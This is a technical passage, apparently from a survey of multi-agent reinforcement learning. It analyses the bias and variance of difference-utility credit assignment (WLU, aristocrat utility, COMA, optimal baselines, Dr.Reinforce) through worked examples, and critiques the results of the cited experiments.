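Both estimates of the advantage are unbiased, but the updated probability can still be biased. When a probability is already close to one, an overestimate can add almost nothing to it, while an underestimate can lower it a great deal. When the noise is small compared with the temperature, this bias is roughly proportional to the variance, so a subtraction that removes most of the variance also removes most of the bias. Wolpert cautioned in 2003 that lower variance was not known to guarantee more accurate Brouwer updates when all the agents update at once.

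### Missing moves and forced samples

At T = 1 agent 1 should play its worse move with probability 0.018, so it would never play that move in 16% of blocks of 100 rounds. In a team of 50 such agents, about eight would have no samples of their worse move in a typical block, and so no average for it. The variance formula would also fail for that move, because it divides by the number of samples. A program that fills in zero for the missing average makes things worse, because on the raw score it would treat a move worth 15 points as worth nothing.

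One remedy is the forced round that Lee and Wolpert used in their spin-glass experiment. Wolpert and colleagues call this crude and add that the other agents' moves in the forced round must come from their current strategies. The estimate from that round then has the right expected value, but it is very noisy because it rests on a single round.

The other agents should not learn from a round in which an agent was forced to play a missing move. For example, if agent 2 plays move 1 with probability 0.01 and blocks have 20 rounds, the move is missing from 82% of blocks. If the other agents learn from the forced rounds, they see move 1 in about 5% of rounds instead of 1%, and they adapt to a strategy agent 2 isn't playing.

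Macready and Wolpert suggest removing a move from the agent's options once its probability is small enough. This also reduces the noise for the other agents. But the agent then cannot return to the move if changes in the others' behaviour later make it valuable.

If only one move is missing from a block, an agent that can compute WLU can simply clamp to that move. The agent's utility for playing the move is then zero by definition, so it knows the move's average utility without sampling it.

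### Reusing older blocks

Large blocks are slow, so Wolpert and colleagues also reuse earlier ones. They take a weighted average of the estimates from all blocks so far, reducing each estimate's weight by a constant factor with every new block. They report that this "ageing" typically allows much smaller blocks. But the old estimates reflect strategies that the other agents no longer use, and no term subtracted from the utility can correct for that.

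Suppose agent 2 raises its probability of playing 1 by 0.1 per block, so that agent 1's true advantage rises by 0.4 per block. If each block is weighted half as much as the next, the data is one block old on average, so the estimate is 0.4 too low on average, and its variance falls to a third. With the counts from the 25-round block, this weighting helps the raw score, which is noisy, by cutting its expected squared error from 23.55 to about 8. It slightly hurts the inverse-count AU, which is already accurate, by raising its error from 0.16 to 0.21.

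Difference utilities do protect against a worse problem with old data. With small blocks, an agent may have a recent average for the move it makes often but only an old one for the move it makes rarely. Suppose agent 1 last tried move 1 when every agent was choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability, and agents 3 and 4 have since settled on always playing 1. The average raw score after move 0 has risen from 15 to 25, while the old average for move 1 is still 19. Agent 1 concludes that move 1, its better move, lowers the team's score by 6 points. If it instead subtracts the score with x₁ = 0 from each raw score, its averages are 0 for move 0 and 4 for move 1, and neither is affected by the change in agents 3 and 4.

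This protection disappears if the clamp changes between the two averages. The fault shows up as a jump in an agent's estimates right after the change.

### When every agent updates at once

An agent that makes a Brouwer update chooses the best strategy against what the others were doing. If all the agents update at the same time, each one responds to strategies the others no longer use. Macready and Wolpert call this "thrashing". Zero bias does not prevent it, because it can happen even when every average is exact.

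In the earlier example, two agents earn 10 points if they choose the same number and nothing otherwise. Suppose T is 4, and agent 1 plays move 1 with probability 0.9 and agent 2 with probability 0.1. Each agent shifts toward the move the other is more likely to play, so after one simultaneous update the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88. After the next update they are 0.87 and 0.13. The probabilities keep swapping indefinitely, settling at about 0.86 and 0.14, and the agents earn an average of 2.5 points, compared with 5 if both chose by flipping fair coins.

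If agent 1 updates first and agent 2 then responds to the new strategy, both end up at about 0.14 and earn 7.5 points. Wolpert notes that when the agents share one objective, updating one of them at a time can never make that objective worse.

In *Dynamics of coordinate ascent variational inference*, Plummer, Pati and Bhattacharya (2020) worked out fully how this update behaves for two coupled switches, which is the same game on a different scale. Both schedules settle on even odds when the coupling is weak (here, a temperature above 5), but only the simultaneous one can cycle when the coupling is strong.

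Statisticians use the same kind of update to approximate complicated probability distributions, and the same fault appears in larger problems. In *Stability of Sequential and Parallel Coordinate Ascent Variational Inference*, Pati (2026) fitted a regression with 50 candidate variables, half of them irrelevant, to 200 observations. Updating the variables in turn improved the objective steadily until it levelled off, while updating them together made it diverge. Pati also proves that the simultaneous version is likely to be unstable near the solution if all the true effects are large and the number of variables is more than about a quarter of the number of observations. The theorem doesn't quite explain the experiment, which is right at that ratio and has true effects of zero for half its variables.

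Macready and Wolpert list several remedies besides taking turns. An agent can average its estimates over past blocks, which adds inertia, try to predict what the others will do next, or move only part of the way to the recommended strategy. In the matching game, moving halfway stops the cycle, but from that starting point it leads the agents towards even odds, where they score 5 points. Even odds are a saddle point, so if both agents then lean slightly towards the same number, the lean grows until they reach 7.5 points.

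Gradient steps are safer when all the agents update at once, because each agent's gradient is part of the gradient of the objective F. With exact averages and small enough steps, F increases, but steps that are too large can overshoot.

### Newton steps against reinforcement learning

The agents in the 1999 bar experiment used a common form of reinforcement learning that amounts to simultaneous Brouwer updating with aged data. In *Adaptive, distributed control of constrained multi-agent systems*, Bieniawski and Wolpert compared it with nearest-Newton updating on three problems.

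The first problem was to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Each agent positioned the queen in one row, subject to 84 constraints, and updated after every 10 samples. Both methods used the same multipliers for the constraints. Over 50 random trials at each temperature, Brouwer updating solved the puzzle less often overall, but at some temperatures the Newton version was no better. Bieniawski and Wolpert's conclusion that their approach performs better in all three domains is therefore a little too strong.

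The bar problem gave a clearer result. The game was the same as in 1999, and the agents learned from WLU with blocks of one round. After 1,000 rounds, the Newton version's score, averaged over 20 runs, was higher than Brouwer updating's at every temperature. At T = 0.01, the Newton version improved much faster at first. Brouwer updating caught up several hundred rounds later but then oscillated without further progress, while the Newton version kept improving.

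The third problem was to pack 60 items into as few bins as possible, when 20 bins of capacity 100 were enough. With a penalty for overfilling, the two methods overfilled a similar number of bins, but the Newton version exceeded the capacity by much less in total. With multipliers instead of the penalty, very few bins were overfull, but the packings used about five more bins than necessary.

The bar result doesn't isolate the advantage of the Newton direction, because the Newton version used a step size of 0.01 while a Brouwer update moves all the way to its target. Small steps alone might have stopped the oscillation, as they do in the matching game. The low temperature and single-round blocks also put Brouwer updating at a disadvantage, since its exponential distorts noisy estimates most when T is small. A Brouwer update that moved 1% of the way would have been a fairer comparison.

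### When nobody knows the formula for the score

Agents can't compute AU or WLU if the score comes from a real system that cannot be rerun. Lee and Wolpert propose using the other agents' strategies as another source of information. At the end of each block, every agent announces its probabilities, and all agents see the joint moves and their scores.

They tested this on a bar problem with 100 agents and four nights, as follows.

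1. The agents play a block of real rounds and record each joint move and its score.
2. A simple model predicts the score of any other joint move as a weighted average of the recorded scores. The weight is exp(−2d), where d adds up the differences in attendance over the four nights.
3. Each agent draws artificial joint moves from the announced strategies and scores them with the model.
4. It combines the two estimates for each of its moves, giving weight 1 − α to the real rounds and α to the artificial ones, and takes a gradient step.

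Here α is a mixing weight, not a step size. The model's weights fall so fast with distance that its prediction is nearly always close to the score of the most similar recorded round. The model can still help because the score depends only on how many agents attend each night, so a round in which one agent chose Tuesday is also evidence about what would happen if a different agent chose it.

Lee and Wolpert compared α = 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 over a range of temperatures and reported that the artificial data improved the objective reached after 20 blocks. The data also helped in the 50-spin problem, where similarity in the model was the number of matching spins. In another test on the bar problem, they trained the model on the previous block as well as the current one. Over 80 simulations, this gave better results after 10 blocks, with only 20 real rounds and 40 artificial ones per block.

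Two of the printed formulas need correcting before anyone reuses the method. The score omits the attendance factor of the usual bar problem, so as written, it would be best for all 100 agents to attend on the same night. The combined estimate divides the total for each move by the number of samples in the block instead of the number in which the agent made that move, which multiplies every average by the frequency of the move. For agent 1 in the four-agent team, which plays move 1 a fifth of the time, this would turn an average of 19 for move 1 into 3.8 and an average of 15 for the other move into 12, making the better move look far worse. Both are probably misprints, since agents following the formulas literally would be solving a different problem.

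Even with the right formulas, the combined estimate replaces part of the real score with a prediction, so it is not a difference utility. Any error in the predicted advantage of a move enters the gradient with weight α. More artificial rounds reduce the noise but not this error. Lee and Wolpert accept the bias in exchange for lower variance, and at the block sizes they used, the lower variance outweighed the bias.

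The agents could have kept the guarantee by fitting the same model only to earlier blocks and subtracting its predictions from the real score. Lee and Wolpert did not test this version.

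## Moves that change what happens later

The zero-bias proof assumes that each agent moves once and the score follows immediately. In many tasks, agents move several times, and an early move changes the situations they all face later. A term computed from those later situations can then depend on an agent's own early move, even if it excludes that agent's later moves.

A two-step example shows the problem. Agent 1 first plays 0 or 1, and that number becomes the state. At the second step, the team earns 1 point in state 1 and nothing in state 0, whatever the agents do then. Playing 1 first is therefore worth 1 point more than playing 0.

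Suppose the designer gives agent 1 a WLU at each step by subtracting the reward a default move would have earned in the state actually reached. The first step gives no reward either way, so the difference is 0. The second step gives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, but the default move would have earned the same, so the difference is again 0. Agent 1's total is 0 whichever move it made first, so its estimated gradient for that move is zero, and it never learns to play 1.

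Each subtraction is correct for the move made at that step, since the second move is worth nothing. The error comes from using the same differences to judge the first move. The amount subtracted at the second step equals the state, which agent 1 chose.

### Three valid repairs

To compare the repairs, suppose agent 2 also tosses a fair coin worth 10 points at the second step. The table shows what agent 1 would learn about its first move.

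| What agent 1 learns from | Average after 0 | Average after 1 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's total | 5 | 6 | 25 |
| Total minus default-move rewards in the states reached | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total minus the total of a rerun with first move 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total minus 5, a number fixed in advance | 0 | 1 | 25 |

Only the second row is wrong, and it has no noise, so low variance alone doesn't show that a utility is good here.

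One fix is to treat an agent's whole policy as a single move, where a policy is a rule that fixes the agent's move in every situation. Each agent draws its policy independently of the others before the episode begins, and the original proof then applies to the episode's total score. The collective-intelligence framework allows this because an agent's initial state can include the program it will run. The difficulty is the number of alternatives. Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert point out in *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents* that four possible moves over ten steps give 4¹⁰ sequences, more than a million.

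A second repair is to rerun the system from the moment of the agent's move, with a default move in its place. The rerun's total doesn't depend on what the agent actually did, provided that the other agents can respond to the new situation. If the simulator instead replays their recorded moves, and one of them had copied the agent, the subtracted term again depends on the agent's actual move. Each move of each agent needs its own rerun, so ten agents taking ten steps each would need 100 reruns per episode. The one-step replays in Moghaddasi's wildfire benchmark need less computation, but each starts from the state actually reached, so their sum credits a fire crew for the burning it prevents within each step and omits the burning it prevents later.

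The simplest repair is to subtract, for each move, only a quantity that was fixed before the move took effect, and to leave the later rewards unchanged. Agent 1 then judges its first move by the total minus 5. It can still subtract the default reward in the state reached when judging its second move, because that state is fixed by then. COMA, a later method for neural networks, subtracts in this way, while Dr.Reinforce subtracts from every reward.

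This repair leaves in the noise from agent 2's coin. But agent 1's move doesn't affect that coin, so subtracting the coin's 10 points would also be valid, even though the coin is flipped later. A designer who knows what the agent can influence can therefore remove more noise without a rerun.

### Clamping everything the agent influences

Wolpert and Tumer build this knowledge into the WLU through what they call an effect set. The full record of an episode contains the state of every agent and of the environment at every step. The effect set of an agent's move is every entry in that record that would change if the move changed, including the move itself. To compute the WLU, the designer clamps all these entries, usually to zero, and subtracts the score of the altered record from the score of the original.

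In the two-step example, the effect set contains agent 1's first move and the state it produces. Clamping both to 0 leaves only agent 2's coin in the subtracted term, so agent 1's utility is 1 after move 1 and 0 after move 0, with no noise. This matches the result of the rerun without running anything, and the clamped record doesn't have to describe something that could happen.

The utility satisfies the zero-bias condition because the designer clamps every entry that depends on the agent's move, replacing it with a constant. The subtracted term then depends only on earlier events and on the other agents' states when the agent moved. Clamping more entries than necessary also keeps the bias at zero, although it can leave more noise in the utility. If an agent's move eventually affects everything, the designer clamps the whole record. The subtracted term is then a constant, so the agent is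 in effect learning from G.

The set of clamped entries also has to be the same for all of the agent's moves. The 2002 routing paper defines the effect set at a single history, as the entries that respond to a small change in the move there, and this can give the best move a lower utility than a mediocre one. Suppose an agent picks a number x between −1 and 1, and the next state, which is also the score, is 1 − x². The best choice is x = 0, but a small change in x there has no first-order effect on the state, so the state isn't in the effect set and isn't clamped. The utility is then 1 − 1 = 0. At x = 0.5 the state is in the set and is clamped to 0, so the utility is 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* avoids this problem by including every entry that the agent's move could affect in any history.

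If a shared past makes the agent's moves and the others' states vary together, the WLU with the right effect set is still factored, but an agent that pools all its rounds gets a biased estimate, as in the earlier example with the shared coin.

### When the designer has to guess the effect set

In a team of learners, almost any move can eventually affect almost everything, because it changes what the others experience and so what they learn. Designers therefore have to guess at each agent's effect set. In the bar game, Wolpert and colleagues counted only an agent's own picks and ignored how the other agents might react in later weeks, and the teams still reached the optimum.

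The guess for the routing experiments was cruder. The cost of passing through a router depended on its average load over recent steps, so a packet sent now would also raise costs for later traffic. Wolpert and Tumer left out these later costs so that a router could learn from each wave of traffic as soon as it ended. They also ignored how one router's decision would change what other routers observed and learned. Because of these omissions, the routing utilities were only approximately factored, and their gradient estimates cannot have zero bias, whatever the other routers do.

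They defend some omissions as deliberate. If a move has only slight effects through some part of the system, including that part in the effect set may add more noise than information. Their guess also included all traffic to the same destination, even traffic the router's decision couldn't have affected. They expected this to slow learning without changing which decisions the routers settled on.

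An omission can do more than make an agent's estimate less precise. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes a variant of the bar game in which each leader has two followers, who always attend on the night the leader picks. The team gets 1 point if all three attend on night 1 and nothing if they attend on night 0. The scoring formula also assigns values to combinations that never occur. Suppose it gives 3 points when the leader attends on night 0 and both followers attend on night 1.

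| Entries clamped to night 0 | Leader's utility for night 0 | Leader's utility for night 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader and both followers | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Leader only | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

Records of impossible events are harmless only when the effect set is complete. With the full effect set, the leader learns to pick night 1. If the designer omits the followers from the set, the altered record moves the leader to night 0 but leaves the followers on night 1, and the leader learns the wrong night.

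Wolpert and Tumer propose correcting the guesses while the team is running. A program uses past attendance to find the two other agents whose choices correlate most with each agent's, and adds them to that agent's set. Choices can correlate without one agent influencing the other, but including an unaffected agent usually only adds some noise. The limit of two is riskier, because an agent correlated by chance could take the place of a real follower.

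### Removing one agent's contribution without a rerun

Effect sets remove little noise in a system whose parts all mix, because every agent influences every entry. Wolpert and Lawson found a way to get the result of a rerun in some systems of this kind. Their agents move once, at the start of an episode, and the system then evolves by a Markovian rule, meaning that each state depends only on the one before it. Some parts of the system are not under any agent's control. Computing every agent's WLU directly would require clamping each agent's first move in turn and running the system again, which takes 50 reruns for 50 agents.

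If the rule is linear, none of these reruns is necessary. The final state is then a sum of contributions, one for each starting value. Agent i's contribution is its move xᵢ times a fixed list of numbers cᵢ, which records how much one unit of its move adds to each part of the final state. The final state without agent i is therefore

final state without i = observed final state − xᵢcᵢ.

Suppose one unit from agent 1 adds (1, 3) to a two-part final state, and one unit from agent 2 adds (2, 1). If both play 1, the final state is (3, 4). Subtracting agent 1's contribution leaves (2, 1), the same state that a rerun without agent 1 would produce. The score can be any function of the final state. If it is the product of the two parts, agent 1's WLU is 12 − 2 = 10. The subtracted term does not depend on agent 1's move, so the utility has zero bias if the agents draw their moves independently.

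When a rule contains products of two starting values, Wolpert and Lawson treat each product as an extra starting value, which makes the rule linear again. An agent's move appears in as many products as there are agents, so with 50 agents they subtract 50 contributions instead of one. Extending this approach to arbitrary rules can take far more computation, because the expanded list can need an entry for every joint move. With 50 agents that each have two moves, that is about 10¹⁵ entries.

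For general smooth rules, the designer approximates the final state that would have occurred without an agent's move. Each agent raises a number by a small step, lowers it or leaves it alone, and the designer estimates the final state without that change from the slope of the rule at the actual starting point. That slope can depend on the agent's move, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly. But small steps keep the relative error small, because the error shrinks with the square of the step while the true effect of the move shrinks in proportion to the step.

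Wolpert and Lawson also tested agents that see only 75% or 25% of the final state, using 50 agents, a spin-glass score and many random linear rules. One utility takes the full score and subtracts a score computed from the visible part with the agent's contribution removed. It is a proper difference utility, but the two scores cover different parts of the system, so much of the noise remains. The other utility computes both scores from the visible part. This cancels more noise, but it omits whatever the agent does to the hidden part, so the utility is neither factored nor unbiased.

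All of these utilities outperformed the full team score. The biased version's advantage, mentioned earlier, appeared when 75% was visible, even though factoredness fell to about 90% by Wolpert and Lawson's measure.

Wolpert and Lawson's experiments with the approximation show where this trade can fail. The agents had to find a direction in which a complicated score kept rising. When the score had as many rising directions as falling ones, the biased utility beat the unbiased one with either 75% or 25% of the system visible. They then made the problem harder by making falling directions more common. The biased utility with 75% visible still did well, but the one with 25% visible came last of all six utilities, below the team score.

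### Collecting tokens on a grid

Tumer and colleagues tested difference utilities on agents that have to learn whole sequences of moves. The agents walk around a grid where some squares hold a token worth between 0 and 1. The first agent to enter such a square collects the token, which then disappears until the next episode. The score is the total value collected. Each agent sees only its own location and learns by Q-learning, which estimates the future reward for moving in each direction from each square.

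Under the WLU here, the agent's reward at each step is the value the team collected minus the value the others would have collected at that step if the agent had been absent for the whole episode. Over the episode, these rewards add up to the team's score minus the score without the agent.

A small example in the paper shows why the whole history matters. Two agents can each take two steps, and there are two tokens, worth 10 and 5. Agent 1 walks towards the token worth 10 and will reach it at the second step. Agent 2 can take that token at the first step, or walk the other way and take the token worth 5 at the second.

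| Reward for agent 2 | Takes the 10 | Takes the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own tokens | 10 | 5 |
| Default move subtracted in the state reached | 10 + 0 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Agent removed from the whole episode | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Team's score | 10 | 15 |

Taking the token worth 10 gains the team nothing, because agent 1 would have collected it one step later. Only the third row shows this, with a penalty of 10 at the second step. The step-by-step subtraction omits the loss because it starts from a grid where the token is already gone.

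The calculation keeps the other agents' recorded paths. This works here because the agents see only their own locations, so a missing token doesn't change where they go within an episode, apart from any effect of learning during it. It would be risky in general. If the agents could see the tokens, agent 1 might turn towards a different token after agent 2 took one, and the subtracted term would then depend on agent 2's actions through agent 1's recorded path.

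Tumer and colleagues also tried the AU. Since they couldn't average over a million sequences, they averaged over the four directions the agent could have taken from where it stood at the latest step. This has the same flaw as the two-step example. An agent surrounded by four equally valuable tokens gets nothing for collecting one, so it gets no credit for having walked there.

The experiments compared both utilities with the team's score and with a selfish reward for the agent's own tokens. In the first, 10 agents took 10 steps on a 10 × 10 grid. Agents with the WLU or the approximate AU were nearly optimal. Agents with the team's score learned slowly, and selfish agents did worse than agents moving at random. With 100 agents taking 32 steps on a 32 × 32 grid, the order was much the same, but the team's score was even harder to learn from. Despite its flaw, the approximate AU did well on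 these grids, but no better than the WLU, which is simpler to compute.

A replication by 't Hoen and Bohte, in *COllective INtelligence with Sequences of Actions*, weakens the comparison with selfish agents. In the original set-up, the learning rate, which determines how far each new reward shifts an estimate, started near 1 and was still 0.2 after 20,000 visits to a square. With this schedule the selfish agents scored about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, as in the original experiment. With a constant rate of 0.1 they reached about 0.8 within 300 episodes. The WLU agents matched the original result in a good run, but their average over 100 runs was lower. 't Hoen and Bohte concluded that this grid didn't require much coordination, and designed two that did.

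The first was a 10 × 10 grid with a token worth 1 on every square except the starting one. Eight agents had ten moves each and had to spread out. Agents trained on the selfish reward or the team's score reached about 0.8, and those trained on the WLU reached only 0.82. The WLU agents had learned to circle over squares they had already emptied, so 't Hoen and Bohte added a penalty for revisiting a square, which improved the result.

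The second was an 11 × 11 grid with tokens of different values along the edge. The agents could collect all the tokens in five steps if each went to a different one. Selfish agents crowded around the valuable tokens and peaked at about 0.5, while agents rewarded with the team's score climbed slowly to about 0.7. Agents rewarded with the WLU and the added penalty learned to collect every token.

These results are weaker evidence for the WLU than they appear. The penalty depends on the agent's own path, so the reward with which agents collected every token was not a difference utility. The WLU calculation also seems to contain a mistake. When two agents reach a token at the same moment, removing one of them changes nothing, so its reward should be zero, as 't Hoen and Bohte's formula gives. But their description of the algorithm subtracts the token's full value from the agent's reward. An agent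 can avoid this loss by staying on squares it has already emptied, so the mistake may have caused some of the circling that the penalty was meant to stop.

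## Policy gradients with neural networks

An agent on the token grid could keep a separate estimate for every square and direction. An agent that fights in a video game or writes text almost never meets the same situation twice, so it can't group its rounds by situation. Designers instead give it a neural network that takes the agent's observations and outputs a probability for each move. The agent learns by adjusting the network's parameters, using the gradient estimate introduced earlier, which multiplies a score by the slope of a log-probability.

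### The gradient and its baseline

Write πᵢ(xᵢ | oᵢ) for the probability that agent i's network gives to move xᵢ after observation oᵢ, and ∇ for the slope with respect to the network's parameters. Changing these parameters changes the expected score only through πᵢ, so the gradient is a sum of terms ∇πᵢ · G, averaged over what the others do. Since ∇πᵢ = πᵢ · ∇ log πᵢ, the sum turns into an average over the moves the agent actually makes:

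∇E[G] = E[G(x) · ∇ log πᵢ(xᵢ | oᵢ)].

One round is therefore enough for an unbiased but noisy estimate of the gradient. This estimate is called the score-function gradient, or REINFORCE. "Score" here is the statistical term for ∇ log π, not the team's score. In a task with many steps, we multiply each move's ∇ log π by the return, the sum of the rewards from that step onwards.

Now let the agent subtract a baseline b from G. Suppose that, given oᵢ, b is independent of the agent's current move. Then

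E[b · ∇ log πᵢ | oᵢ] = E[b | oᵢ] · Σ πᵢ ∇ log πᵢ = E[b | oᵢ] · ∇ Σ πᵢ = E[b | oᵢ] · ∇1 = 0.

The first equality follows from independence, which makes the average of a product equal the product of the averages. The rest repeats the earlier argument that the slopes average to zero.

The baseline can use information the agent never saw, such as the full state of the game or the other agents' simultaneous moves, as long as that information doesn't help predict xᵢ once oᵢ is known. All the agents can share one network. The gradient then has one term per agent, and the contribution of each agent's baseline to its own term averages to zero if the agents draw their moves with separate random numbers.

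The condition can fail when agents choose in turn. If agent 2 sees agent 1's move before choosing, agent 2's move carries information about agent 1's, and so does any baseline that holds agent 2's actual move fixed. This caused the error in the copying example, where the subtraction credited agent 1 with 6 points instead of 16. Moves made before agent 1's turn are always safe to use in the baseline.

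### COMA

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, carried the aristocrat utility over to neural networks. Their method, COMA, trains an extra network called a critic to predict the return Q(s, x) from the full state s and the joint move x. Each agent then learns from its advantage,

Aᵢ(s, x) = Q(s, x) − Σ πᵢ(xᵢ′ | oᵢ) · Q(s, (xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ)).

This is the AU weighted by the agent's own probabilities, with a predicted return in place of the score. The agents need the critic only during training, and afterwards each one acts on its own observations.

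The critic takes the other agents' moves as input and outputs one value for each move of agent i, so a single pass supplies every term of the formula. With five agents and ten moves each, it has ten outputs, while a network with a separate output for each joint move would need 100,000.

COMA also avoids the circularity of the original AU. It uses each advantage to adjust the network and doesn't keep old averages to compare with new ones. By the proof above, the baseline also contributes nothing to the mean gradient for any network weights.

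Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, which they could not easily rerun from a chosen state. Each agent controlled one unit and saw only as far as its weapon could reach. The researchers trained every method 35 times on each map. The table gives average win percentages.

| Units | Hand-coded rule | Separate critics (better of two versions) | Central critic minus average over all moves | COMA |
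|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 39 | 47 |

The last two columns isolate the effect of the baseline. Both methods use a central critic for Q, but one subtracts the average return over all agents' actions, while COMA subtracts the average over only the agent's own actions. COMA scores 4 to 10 points higher on every map, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap on three of the four. Most of the gain over separate critics comes from centralising the critic, so the table supports a weaker claim than that of Foerster and colleagues, who call the counterfactual baseline crucial. On the mixed team, the average COMA run also did worse than a simple rule under which units advance and concentrate their fire.

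### The baseline with the least variance

Weighting by the agent's own probabilities was not the best choice when agents averaged piles, and it isn't the best choice here either. Fix the state and the others' moves, and write ℓ for the slope ∇ log πᵢ. The mean of (G − b)ℓ is the same for every b, so the variance is lowest when the average squared length, E[(G − b)²|ℓ|²], is lowest. Setting its derivative with respect to b to zero gives

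b* = E[G · |ℓ|²] / E[|ℓ|²].

This is an AU whose weights are proportional to πᵢ(xᵢ)|ℓ(xᵢ)|². Any other baseline adds (b − b*)² · E[|ℓ|²] to the variance.

Most networks that choose from a list of moves end in a softmax, which takes one number per move and turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling. The slope of a move's log-probability is 1 minus its probability with respect to its own number, and minus another move's probability with respect to that move's number. With two moves of probability p and 1 − p, |ℓ|² is 2(1 − p)² after the first and 2p² after the second. Multiplying each by its move's probability gives weights in the ratio (1 − p) to p. Each move's weight is the other move's probability, so the weights are inversely proportional to the moves' own probabilities, just as the best weights for piles were inversely proportional to the counts.

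The effect is large in the four-agent team, where agent 1 plays move 1 with probability 0.2. The gradient estimates in every row below have a mean of 4, which is the true gradient with respect to that probability.

| What agent 1 subtracts | Variance from one round | Variance from 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,659 | 106 |
| The average score, 15.8 | 625 | 25 |
| COMA's weighting, 0.2 on move 1 | 49 | 1.96 |
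| Inverse weighting, 0.8 on move 1 | 4 | 0.16 |

With inverse weights, agent 1's utility is 0.2δ after move 1 and −0.8δ after move 0, where δ is the amount that move 1 adds in that round. The slopes are 5 and −1.25, so utility times slope is δ in both cases, and the agent's own draw adds no noise. The 25-round variance is 0.16, the same minimum that the inverse-count AU reached.

Kuba, Wen and colleagues derived this baseline for teams in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*. They bound the variance that teammates add to an agent's gradient, and show that the bound grows in proportion to the number of teammates under the shared return but does not depend on their number under COMA. What COMA leaves is noise from the agent's own exploration, which the optimal baseline minimises. Computing |ℓ|² over all of a network's parameters would be slow, so they compute it over the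 inputs to the softmax. The weights are then proportional to

πᵢ(xᵢ) · [1 + Σ πᵢ(xᵢ′)² − 2πᵢ(xᵢ)],

with the sum running over all of the agent's moves.

Macready and Wolpert's weights for the nearest-Newton rule reduce to the same formula when each move's count matches its probability. For moves with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, both give weights of 0.23, 0.48 and 0.29. They match because the gradient with respect to the softmax inputs is each move's probability times its average advantage, which is also the nearest-Newton direction. The example also shows that the inverse rule is exact only for two moves. Kuba and colleagues say their baseline raises the weight of rarely chosen moves. It does relative to COMA, but the rarest move here still has the smallest weight.

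Their numerical example has three moves with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, worth 2, 1 and 100 points. COMA's baseline is 11.7, and the optimal baseline is about 43.7. The variance is 1,321 without a baseline, 1,020 with COMA's (they print 1,015, apparently from rounding) and 673 with the optimal one.

In StarCraft and in simulated robots whose limbs are separate agents, the optimal baseline made training steadier. On one hard map, it raised the win rate of multi-agent PPO, a widely used algorithm, from zero to 90%. But the baseline needs a critic that scores joint moves. Kuba and colleagues ran PPO without generalised advantage estimation, its usual way of reducing noise, to keep the comparison even. The increase therefore doesn't show how much the baseline would add to PPO as people normally run it. Their analysis also assumes that the critic is exact.

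### A model in the baseline and a model in place of the score

That assumption matters because the baseline proof covers only what the agent subtracts. In COMA, the value it subtracts from is a prediction too.

Suppose the critic predicts agent 1's scores correctly after move 0 but 5 points too low after move 1. COMA's estimated advantage of move 1 over move 0 is then 4 − 5 = −1, so agent 1 learns the worse move, and playing more rounds with this critic makes it choose that move more often. If the agent instead subtracts the critic's average prediction from the real score, the baseline is 0.2 · 5 = 1 point too low in every round. This error is the same after both moves, so the estimated advantage is still 4 on average.

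If e(x) is the critic's error, a measured return minus a modelled baseline has no bias under the conditions given earlier, however large e is. A modelled value minus a modelled baseline is off by the average of e(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − e(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) for each pair of moves xᵢ and xᵢ′. These errors cancel if the critic is wrong by the same amount for all of an agent's moves, but even a small error in the difference between moves causes bias.

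*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that COMA's baseline doesn't bias the gradient because it doesn't depend on the agent's action. This is correct about the baseline, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the whole method is unbiased.

Foerster and colleagues prove that COMA converges to a local optimum if the critic is "compatible" with the policy and learns much faster than the policy changes. A compatible critic is a linear function of the slopes ∇ log π. A least-squares fit then leaves errors uncorrelated with those slopes, so the errors don't affect the average gradient. The proof doesn't cover the StarCraft experiments, because their critic was an ordinary multi-layer network trained partly on its own later predictions.

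A prediction can be preferable despite this bias because it averages out the randomness of later events, which a measured return includes. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* makes the same tradeoff with more elaborate baselines, which average a critic's value over the moves of a group of agents. Its convergence proof also requires a compatible critic, and with an ordinary learned critic, its gradient estimate can be biased in the same way as COMA's.

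### Dr.Reinforce

In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues tried to avoid the critic altogether. A critic that learns from its own predictions is chasing a moving target, whereas the reward for a single step is an ordinary quantity to fit. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, computes an AU from the reward at every step and adds these up. For a move at time t, the agent's signal is

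Σ γᵏ · [rₜ₊ₖ − Σ πᵢ(xᵢ′) · R(sₜ₊ₖ, (xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ))],

where the outer sum runs over the steps k from 0 to the end, γ discounts later rewards and x₋ᵢ are the others' moves at that step. Dr.Reinforce needs the formula for the reward R. A second version, Dr.ReinforceR, trains a network to predict R and uses it only in the subtracted term.

Castellini and colleagues tested both methods on 10 × 10 grids, with ten training runs per method. In one task, agents had to spread out over as many landmarks as there were agents. COMA and Dr.ReinforceR both learned good policies with three agents. In larger teams, both fell short of Dr.Reinforce, although Dr.ReinforceR stayed ahead of COMA. In the other task, a team of predators had to keep a randomly moving prey in sight. Dr.ReinforceR matched or nearly matched Dr.Reinforce, which was given the reward function, while COMA with five or eight predators did worse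 than agents that learned independently from the shared return. The reward network also predicted its target more accurately than COMA's critic did, especially in the landmark task, although its errors in that task on randomly drawn situations and moves grew with the size of the team. One weakness of the comparison is that Castellini and colleagues tuned every method's learning rates with three agents and reused them for the larger teams, where COMA did worst.

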